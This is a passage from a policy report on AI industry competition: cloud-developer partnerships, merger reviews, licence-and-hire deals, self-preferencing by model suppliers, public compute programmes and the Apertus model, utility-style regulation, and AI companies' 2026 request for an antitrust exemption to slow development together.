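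A stake in one developer can give a cloud company a reason to refuse to serve its rivals. Suppose the cloud company earns $10 million by renting chips to a start-up that can't get them elsewhere. Refusing the start-up would send customers to the cloud company's partner and add $50 million to the partner's profit. The cloud company would lose $10 million by refusing if it had no stake in the partner, but a 27% stake would make its share of the extra profit worth $13.5 million, leaving it $3.5 million ahead. The staff raised this kind of conflict as a possibility but didn't report that any cloud company had acted on it.

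Leaving a cloud provider can be slow and expensive. OpenAI was apparently still moving its work to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so. A developer that has promised to spend billions with its current provider may have to pay for two clouds during the move.

The study's most worrying evidence concerns confidential information. At least one cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some partners also exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. All three cloud companies build their own models, so they can use what they learn to compete with the developers they fund. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation."

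Alliances can also reduce the number of serious competitors. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it didn't make sense to pay for both their own model and a partner's. At least one developer effectively had to put new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it offered them itself, which made it harder to win customers away from the partner.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible harm to competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the section or treat it with great scepticism. He also thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies, and wanted the FTC to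 stop them from controlling AI innovators without overregulating the industry.

Ferguson's objection to the evidence is fair. The documents show what the partners could do to competitors, but the staff would have needed information from those competitors to show actual harm.

### Whether the alliances counted as mergers

European authorities could block these deals under merger law only if one company had gained enough influence over another. The European Commission requires lasting "decisive influence", which usually means control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act on "material influence", a much lower standard, and Germany's Federal Cartel Office also reviews deals that fall short of control. The target usually also needs to do enough business in the authority's jurisdiction.

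| Authority and date | Deal | Why it went no further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, November 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI | OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft probably gained influence in 2019 |
| EU, June 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| UK, September 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | The deal was a merger but didn't threaten competition |
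| EU, September 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | National authorities withdrew their requests for a review after the Illumina judgment |
| UK, September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small |
| UK, November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | Google had not gained material influence |
| Germany, November 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | The deal was a merger, but Inflection had no substantial business in Germany |
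| UK, March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but it had not become control |

Timing largely explains why regulators did not treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. OpenAI was a small research organisation in 2019, so Microsoft's influence over it attracted little attention. By the time OpenAI mattered to competition, that influence was no longer new, and merger law deals with changes in control. The CMA also took 15 months to decide the case, and Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights during that time.

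None of these decisions approved the terms of the contracts. Authorities can still apply the rules on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance, for example if an exclusive contract denies rivals the chips they need. In the United States, the government could challenge a 27% stake under the Clayton Act without proving control, though it would have to show that the stake might substantially lessen competition.

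### Taking the staff and leaving the company

Large technology companies have made several licence-and-hire deals like Nvidia's with Groq. The licence fee can repay the start-up's investors much as a sale would. The start-up keeps its name and often its product but loses many of the people who could have improved it.

The people hired have often taken senior jobs. Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI, and Adept's took over one of Amazon's AI units. Character.AI's former chief executive, Noam Shazeer, became one of three people leading work on Gemini after a deal that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion.

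OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. If Microsoft's rights did contribute to the collapse, they helped Google make these hires. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days, so its product stayed on the market.

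Enforcement has been limited. In its Inflection decision, the CMA established that hiring a team and licensing its technology can amount to a merger, but it cleared the deal. US agencies reportedly looked into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but none of the inquiries is known to have led to a lawsuit. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia and Groq could be a stronger test.

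An authority can object to the combined transaction without stopping anyone from changing jobs, though a ban on these deals could leave employees with lower pay and the start-up's investors with nothing. The harm from a deal depends mainly on what the start-up would have done without it. If it was about to run out of money, the deal probably did customers little harm, but a healthy start-up might have become a serious competitor.

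### When a supplier gains by serving rivals badly

A developer faces a similar conflict of interest when it sells model access to companies that compete with its products. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to coding tools such as Cursor and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. Besanson examines when such a supplier would profit from giving its rivals slower or less reliable service, a form of foreclosure that involves no change in price.

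Suppose the supplier earns $20 a month from each user of its own tool and $5 from each user of a rival tool that runs on its model. It slows the rivals' service, and 100 of their users leave. If 40 of them come to the supplier's tool and the rest go to tools that use other models, it gains $800 a month and loses $500. If only 20 come, it gains $400 and still loses $500. It would lose a further $5,000 a month if a rival with 1,000 remaining users switched to another developer's model.

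In Besanson's model, one supplier chooses how good a service to give itself and its rivals, and then the rivals decide whether to use it. The most profitable difference in service is:

service gap = (1 / *γ*) × [*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) − *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from attracting customers. It depends on the supplier's profit margin on its own product (*m*), its market share (*S*), each rival's share (*s*), and the part of a product's quality that comes from the AI service (*α*). The second term is the lost income from access, where *p* is the fee each rival pays, *ρ* is the chance that a rival uses the supplier, *q* is the quality of service it gets, and *η* is the percentage by which *ρ* rises when *q* improves by 1%. *γ* measures how quickly the cost of providing the service rises with its quality. The supplier discriminates if the first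 term is larger than the second.

A supplier has more reason to foreclose rivals when its own product is very profitable, and less when rivals pay a lot for access or can leave easily. If regulators cap the access fee, the supplier earns less from each rival and has more reason to serve it badly. A price cap would probably need a rule on quality as well.

A supplier could also treat everyone equally until its rivals had built their products around its model, and then let their service get worse. The rivals would stay as long as switching would hurt them more than the worse service did. Or the supplier could keep its best model for itself and a few partners. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at cybersecurity, to about 12 partners. Besanson accepts that such a limit can benefit society if the model is dangerous, so an authority would have to examine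 the reason for the limit.

An auditor could look for discrimination by sending the same tasks through the supplier's own product and through the access it sells to rivals, then comparing delays, error rates, usage limits, available features and how much text the model accepts at once. A lasting gap would be suspicious if neither price nor technical differences explained it. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

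Besanson's figures for individual companies are much weaker than his general argument. He estimates a service gap of about 0.27 for Google, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. But with his published values and 20 equal rivals, his formula can't give a gap above about 0.05, whatever Google's market share. He describes the numbers as illustrative, and they shouldn't guide enforcement.

The model also assumes a single supplier, so it is a poor fit for markets where customers can switch between several good AI models. Microsoft, for example, offers Claude in its Copilot assistant despite owning more than a quarter of OpenAI. The danger is greater where rivals have few alternatives, as they might when computing power is scarce. Bologa quotes a warning by Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices,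 bundling and access to computing power.

### How the alliances helped Google's challengers

The same alliances paid for much of the competition that Google now faces. In 2019 Google already had its own AI chips, data centres and enormous search profits. OpenAI needed a partner with money and computing power, and very few companies could offer enough of either. Microsoft's support helped OpenAI build the models behind ChatGPT, and Amazon's helped Anthropic become a strong competitor to OpenAI and Google. The cloud companies also gave AI developers access to business customers that a young company would have struggled to reach.

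*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) calls the warning that a few dominant firms will stifle AI innovation "mostly wrong". The history of these alliances gives Jamison's view some support, but it is a better justification for the investments than for every term attached to them. Microsoft might not have built a special supercomputer for OpenAI without some exclusivity, but it may not have needed years of it.

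OpenAI eventually negotiated its way out of exclusivity without an antitrust order. That suggests a successful developer can regain some independence, though a smaller one with no other offers would find it much harder.

### If the AI boom ends

Developers would have less bargaining power if investors stopped funding them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like that of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroad crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 companies and began a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith's *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (2026).

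The cloud companies would be well placed to buy in a crash. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they have enough money to bear short-term losses. If AI sales fall, a developer that depends on them has no other business to support it, and it may still owe billions under its computing contracts.

Merger law makes a narrow exception for failing firms. Under the 2023 US guidelines, the merging companies must show that the target probably can't pay its debts in the near future and has little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy. They must also show that the target has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition. The European Commission applies a similar test and also requires that the target's assets would leave the market without the merger.

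Suppose five developers have market shares of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and one of the smallest is about to fail. The HHI starts at 2,800.

| What happens to the failing developer | HHI afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The leader buys it and keeps its customers | 3,600 |
| It closes, and its customers spread out in proportion to the others' shares | About 3,330 |
| Another small developer buys it and keeps its customers | 3,000 |

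In a crash, concentration rises even if the authority blocks every sale, so comparing the leader's purchase with the market before the crash would exaggerate the harm. Finding another buyer is still the best result, but that is hard in a general crash, when the smaller developers are short of money too. The exception would then be easiest to satisfy when many companies were for sale and only the largest could afford them.

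A large company might not need the exception. It could license a failing developer's models and hire its researchers, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it could keep using it without buying OpenAI.

A crash could leave room for firms other than the giants. Anthropic's $131 billion could see it through a long slump, and bankrupt companies might sell their chips cheaply to newcomers. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* predicts that the benefits will spread less widely than after earlier booms, but suggests that open-weight models could support new innovation after a crash. Start-ups that could afford the computing power could keep using these models even if the companies that trained them had closed.

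## Public compute, public models and utility-style regulation

Blocking mergers and exclusive contracts can protect a competitor only if customers spend enough to sustain one. If training costs so much that their spending covers just one or two developers, banning misconduct won't produce another. Governments can then fund an additional supplier or regulate the existing ones.

Subsidizing a second supplier can be expensive. In the Cournot example with a market of size 400 and a fixed cost of 100, a second firm would lose 56, which a government would have to cover. The lower price would raise the combined gains of customers and firms by only about 28, before subtracting the second firm's fixed cost of 100. This is the usual economic argument for regulating a natural monopoly instead of duplicating it. It leaves out other reasons to want a second supplier, such as having a fallback if the first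 cuts off service.

### Public compute in late 2026

Several governments offer computing power to researchers and small companies, or plan to.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Users or results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Pooled from many owners | About 900 research teams and educators since 2024 |
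| California's CalCompute | Awaiting funds | None | A plan, due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI factories | About €600 million for the biggest | 25,000 at the most powerful | 19 sites |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which the EU has committed €1 billion | 220,000 to 600,000 planned | No winners yet |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | About £350 million for two sites by 2030, and an extra £1 billion for expansion | 5,448 from Nvidia and 1,024 from Intel | Over 350 projects at Cambridge |

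NAIRR mostly connects academics with machines that other organisations own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the pilot, says it has more than 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) explains in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the $35 million pays for a portal, training and user support. For a sense of scale, a related network of academic machines, the National Research Platform (2026), has just over 1,400 graphics chips (GPUs) across 84 organisations.

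CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still only a plan. The state statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a consortium to design a framework for the cluster. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the consortium can't form until the legislature provides money. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives a January deadline and listed no completed report in August 2026.

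The British programme is small but already in use. It has two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Dawn's users include scientists developing personalised cancer vaccines, according to Government Technology's *£36 million for Cambridge supercomputer*. The government also funded an upgrade, due in spring 2026, to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold (University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*).

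The European Union has the largest plans for public compute. Its existing AI factories, which are attached to supercomputers, offer free support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful has 25,000 processors, Agence Europe reports, and the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* puts the cost of the biggest at €600 million.

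The gigafactories would be several times larger. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* reports a target of four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each smaller site and €1 billion to each larger one, or €5 billion in total, and member states would at least match it (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026)). But the EU has committed only €1 billion of its share. The other €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026).

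Private companies would own and run the gigafactories. The EU and member states would promise to buy computing time, but the EU's purchases would be limited to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Lockwood calculates that if member states pay another 17%, the companies would have to finance the remaining 66% and all the running costs. He thinks this looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource.

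Companies have been slow to commit. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest (European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025)). In October 2026 it postponed the November deadline for formal bids after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). The deadline for the smaller ones is 4 February 2027, because some governments need more time to approve their contributions (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidders often wait until the last day, so the lack of early bids doesn't prove the plan has failed. But even if the Commission chooses winners early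 in 2027, the sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

### Public programmes beside private ones

Colossus, a single cluster in Memphis that xAI built to train its models, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448, or 2.7% as many. The EU's most powerful AI factory has 12.5% as many as Colossus, and the largest planned gigafactory would have half as many. These comparisons are rough because a newer chip can do several times the work of an older one.

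The difference in spending is even larger. In February 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Google's parent company expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well as data centres, but it comes to about $550 million a day. At that rate:

- NAIRR's five-year operations award equals about an hour and a half of Amazon's spending.
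- The UK's extra £1 billion, roughly $1.3 billion, equals less than two and a half days.
- The full €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise from public and private sources, roughly $35 billion, equals about nine weeks.

A government doesn't have to match Amazon's computing capacity to be useful, since most of Amazon's computers serve customers instead of training models. A better test is what users can do with the computing time a programme offers. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. The table compares the GPU-hours required for several models with the amount British users can apply for. Most of the model figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by developers of public models in Singapore and Switzerland.

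| Task | Example | GPU-hours | Available in the UK? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapt a small open-weight model | Singapore's 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION | 1,350 | Yes, through the basic routes |
| Adapt a large one | Singapore's 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION | 76,000 | Yes, through the Innovator route |
| Train a medium-sized model from scratch | Olmo 3.1 | 1.4 million | Just within the largest award in a 2026 science call |
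| Train a competitive open-weight model of late 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | Only with a special allocation |
| Train a large public model | Apertus | 6 million | Only with a special allocation |
| Train a frontier model in 2026 | Extrapolated cost of $3.8 billion | About 1.9 billion | No |

The last row is the extrapolated cost of a final training run divided by $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the published costs of DeepSeek V3 and Olmo. At that rate, the run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 40 years, or a gigafactory with 100,000 chips for just over two years. Newer chips would shorten both times considerably, but a gigafactory would also have other customers.

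British academics can use public compute to do research and adapt existing models, and a few can use it to train a model of moderate size. Applicants to the Innovator route could request up to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, or about 34 chips running continuously. The whole route had an indicative budget of 2 million GPU-hours, according to UKRI, the UK's research funding agency. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a separate call with larger awards, of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

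Isambard-AI could train a model like Apertus in about 46 days using all its chips, but the government would have to turn away every other user. A country can therefore have enough hardware to train a large public model and still not build one, because it divides the computing time among hundreds of projects, which may well be the better use of the hardware.

Free computing time also does little to lower market prices. A start-up that receives 20,000 GPU-hours saves $40,000 at $2 an hour, but it pays the market price for any further hours. To limit what cloud companies can charge, a public supplier would have to sell to anyone at a published price and have enough capacity to do so.

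### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland instead used its machine to build an open model, Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights. They trained only on openly available material and removed websites that had opted out, even if a site opted out after its text had been collected.

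The opening of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips, prompted the project. *Apertus* (2025), the model's first technical report, acknowledges a grant from the supercomputing centre. Lu and colleagues report that training the larger version took 4,096 chips and about 6 million GPU-hours. That is two months of continuous work and would have cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

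The full cost was surely higher. Lu and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project, compared with about 2 million logged in the main training runs. Neither figure includes salaries.

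The table compares the 70-billion-parameter versions with two open-weight models from private companies, using Xu and colleagues' tests. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, nine months before the first Apertus. Scores are percentages, measured with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Gemma 4 31B (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
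| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus was already behind an older model of the same size when it came out. The new version, released in October 2026, is much better than the first but still trails Llama 3.3 on all four tests. Gemma 4 does better with less than half the parameters.

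Lack of compute can't fully explain the Swiss model's weaker performance, because DeepSeek trained a stronger model with fewer than half as many GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues point out that many of the best training techniques are secret or poorly documented, and that good training software can double efficiency. The Swiss team's restrictions on data probably reduced its model's performance somewhat too.

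Apertus has strengths that a commercial developer had little reason to pursue, such as translation into Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Bilingual reviewers gave the small version of Apertus 1.5 an average of 77% for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5%, and a small model from the French developer Mistral scored zero.

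There is less evidence about how many people use Apertus. Five outside companies were hosting it in September 2026, when Xu and colleagues measured its speed on their services, so there is some demand for it. Engineers from 15 organisations also tested the new version before its release. But Switzerland doesn't require public bodies to use Apertus, and its developers didn't design version 1.5 for agents, which makes it less appealing to businesses that want to automate long tasks.

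### A check on prices and a fallback

A public model can lower prices even if few people use it. Suppose a business values a private model's work at $6 per million tokens and a public model's at $4, and hosting companies charge $1 to run the public one. The business would gain $3 from using the public model, so the private developer can't charge more than $3 without losing the sale. If the public model didn't exist and the business had no other alternative, the developer could charge up to $6.

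The public model limits private prices less as it ages. If the value the business places on the public model's work falls to $2, the private developer can charge $5. Lu and colleagues note that commercial developers often replace their models within a year, so a government would need a permanent budget for new versions.

To lower prices, a public model also has to be better than the free alternatives. If a private company's open-weight model is worth $4.50 to the business and also costs $1 to run, the most the private developer can charge is already $2.50, and a public model that is no better doesn't lower that limit. Apertus is roughly in this position in most uses, so it probably has very little effect on the price of AI today.

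A public model is easier to defend as a fallback. If a foreign developer raised its prices, withdrew a model or stopped releasing weights, a government with its own model could keep basic services running. Xu and colleagues report that the hosting company OnPrem.ai compressed the large version of Apertus 1.5 enough to run on a single 96-gigabyte chip, so even a small public agency could afford to run it. But a government can also download someone else's open-weight model today and keep the copy, so the stronger reason to train its own is to have people who know how to train another.

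Singapore's government-funded team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch to learn how, then switched to adapting open-weight models by training them on more text in South-East Asian languages. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter version took about 1% of the GPU-hours used to train Apertus. Adapting open-weight models seems the better choice for most small countries, as long as companies elsewhere keep releasing good ones.

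### Chip suppliers and politics

Public programmes also buy from the companies whose power they are supposed to limit. Alps and Isambard-AI both use Nvidia chips, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls technical help from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE instrumental to the project's success. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the EU's plan also depends on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

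A public buyer can encourage competition between chip suppliers. The UK government says Cambridge's public supercomputer started with Intel chips and its upgrade uses AMD's. A large guaranteed order could help a challenger pay to develop software like that already available to Nvidia's customers, but some researchers would lose time adapting their code to the new chips.

The gigafactories could even strengthen the large American cloud companies. Open Future notes that these companies may become anchor customers, committing early to buy a large share of a site's capacity, and that their services may be exempt from some of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the gigafactories but warns that public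 money could reinforce Europe's dependence on American providers. Bidders must show how they will find other customers over time, but an operator that depends on Microsoft's payments will find it hard to refuse the company's terms.

Public ownership also creates a risk of political control. Lu and colleagues list, as a reason for a government to own a model, control over how it frames history and national identity. A ruling party could use that control to make the model describe its record favourably. Apertus has some protection against this because outsiders can inspect its training data and the published principles that guide its behaviour. A government could also give the money to universities and keep ministers out of decisions about training.

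### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

Governments can instead accept that there will be few suppliers and regulate how they treat customers. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, propose this in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that concentration in the lower layers gives a few companies power over everyone above them. They would apply rules that the United States developed for railways, telephones and other utilities, and add public options. Unlike most antitrust remedies, these rules don't require proof that a company has broken the law.

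Common carriage is the oldest of these rules. A common carrier, such as a railway, must serve, on reasonable terms, anyone who asks. An AI company with this duty couldn't refuse to serve a start-up for competing with the company's own product.

A duty to serve all customers fits cloud computing better than AI models. A cloud company can rent the same chips to almost anyone, but a model developer may have good reason to refuse someone who could use its model for cyberattacks. Rivals could also use guaranteed access to distil the model. A workable rule would allow refusals on published safety grounds and let an outside body review each refusal. It would also need a way to share out chips in a shortage.

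Non-discrimination means giving similar customers the same price and quality. Equal prices alone aren't enough if the supplier also competes with its customers. Suppose a model costs its developer $1 per task to run, and the developer charges every coding tool, including its own, $5 per task to use it. Each tool has other costs of $2 per task. The developer sells its own tool for $6 per task, which a rival with total costs of $7 can't match without losing money. On paper, the developer's coding business loses $1 per task, but its model business makes $4, so the company earns $3.

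Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. A regulator could prevent it by requiring the price of the developer's own tool to cover the access fee plus the tool's other costs. The developer would then have to charge at least $7 for the tool or cut the access fee to $4. But someone would have to check how the developer divided its costs between the model and the tool, and the developer would have an incentive to assign as many as possible to the model.

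### Separating infrastructure from applications

Structural separation removes the need for this check. If different owners ran the model and the coding tool, the tool's owner couldn't sustain a loss of $1 per task. In 1906 Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over coal from other mines. For AI, a government could bar cloud companies from owning model developers, or developers from selling applications.

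The line between models and applications would be hard to draw. A chatbot that searches the web and writes code could count as either, and developers use what they learn from their own products to improve their models. The line between renting out chips and developing models is clearer, but a strict rule separating the two would force Google to split its cloud business from Gemini. It would also have stopped Microsoft from taking a large stake in OpenAI when few others could have paid for OpenAI's computers.

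A separate subsidiary with its own accounts is a milder alternative. The parent company still has some reason to favour the subsidiary, but an auditor can see what each business pays the other. This would be a sensible first step for cloud companies that own models.

### Setting a price that changes every few months

Price caps are the most ambitious of these rules. A company with a fixed cost of $10 billion and a marginal cost of $1 per unit can break even under a $2 cap if it sells 10 billion units. But the regulator has to set the cap before it knows how much the company will sell. If sales reach only 5 billion units, the average cost is $3 and the company loses $5 billion.

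The cap must also pay for failures. If only half of all $10 billion training projects produce a model that sells, a developer needs to recover $20 billion from each success:

break-even price = marginal cost + fixed cost ÷ (chance of success × units sold)

This gives $1 + $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × 10 billion) = $3. A regulator that looked only at the successful model's accounts would set the cap at $2, and investors would not fund the next model. The standard objection to utility regulation is that it weakens the incentive to invest, and this is especially serious for AI because developers have to replace their models so often.

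A regulator could instead let a company recover what it spends plus a fixed rate of return. That protects investment but gives the company little reason to control costs. A developer that earned 8% on every dollar of equipment would want the largest data centre the regulator would approve.

British regulators have often limited price rises to inflation minus X, where X represents expected savings. For British Telecom in 1984, X was 3%. The OECD estimates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% in 27 months, which implies that they roughly halved each year. If a developer's price and costs both start at $100 and costs halve each year, costs will be $25 after two years, ignoring inflation. The price cap would then be $49 if X were 30%, which is too high to restrain prices much, and $9 if X were 70%, which would bankrupt the developer.

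Even a correct price-cap formula works only if the product stays the same. A developer could launch a slightly different model outside the cap, or keep the price per token and make the model use more tokens for each answer. It could also shift its charges to a fee the regulator hadn't capped, as in Athey and Scott Morton's economic model. A regulator might do better to cap only older models and require the developer to keep selling them for a few years. Customers would then have a guaranteed basic service, and the developer could still charge what it liked for its newest models. Public projects such as Apertus publish how much compute they use, which could give regulators a cost figure that doesn't come from the regulated company.

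The case for price caps on frontier models is weak while several developers compete to offer the best one. Caps would be easier to set for cloud computing, which changes more slowly and where an hour on a particular chip is easier to price, but Akimitsu's index for cloud infrastructure is only 1,410, far from a monopoly. Rules against discrimination are easier to justify now, because they leave a developer free to charge enough to recover its investment, and a company that already treats customers equally loses very little.

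Utility regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to control. American telephone regulators long shielded AT&T from competitors, partly so that its profitable long-distance calls could subsidise local service. A regulator that guaranteed an AI developer's income might likewise see a cheaper entrant as a threat to the system. A law that regulates AI developers as utilities should therefore let new firms enter the market and make the price controls expire if enough competitors arrive.

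## The AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption

Under utility regulation, the government sets the terms on which companies compete. In autumn 2026, AI companies asked for permission to agree among themselves on one of those terms, how fast they improve their models. They argued that competition was pushing them to go faster than was safe. But agreements between competitors to hold back a product are among the most suspect under antitrust law.

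### The request and the replies

The idea spread among researchers before their employers took it up. In July employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it didn't ask any company to slow down yet, but wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, as Felstead (2026) wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

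Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the request explicit in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He wanted an exemption from the usual prohibitions on competitors working together, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to his plan, Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

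AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from challengers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made a similar point on 15 September, though he said this was his personal opinion. He objected to companies asking for an exemption and for new regulations at the same time. The objection makes economic sense, because cartels often fail when a newcomer offers customers a better deal, and regulations that keep newcomers out remove that threat.

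Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed cooperation before judging it.

On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI so that it develops at "an intentional pace" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They also wanted states to keep their own AI rules and to be able to enforce federal ones. This approach would need no antitrust exemption, because companies do not make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law.

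Some customers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their lawsuit, reported on 21 September, accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could harm people who pay for their services (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By early October, AI leaders had signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed it and said that self-regulation by large technology companies had already failed (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted the broad exemption by early December.

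### What Section 1 allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Any developer may slow down by itself, for any reason, and announce it. If its rivals read the announcement and slow down too, they break no rule unless they agreed to do so. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit therefore have to show that the four companies reached an agreement, and favourable replies to an essay are weak evidence of one. The companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

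Courts call price-fixing and similar agreements per se illegal and accept no justification for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the challenger to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, such as by producing a better product. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

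*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways developers could cooperate on safety. It identifies the main antitrust concerns as limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. The table applies these concerns to some of the paper's examples.

| Cooperation | Main antitrust concern | Likely treatment |
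| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing safety methods and incident reports | Reports could reveal release dates, costs or customers | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Testing one another's models | The same | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Setting standards for safety tests | The authors could write standards that suit their own models | Rule of reason, lawful if the process is fair |
| Pausing when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold | Products reach customers later | Uncertain |
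| Slowing all work on capabilities | Companies stop competing on quality | Serious risk of per se illegality |

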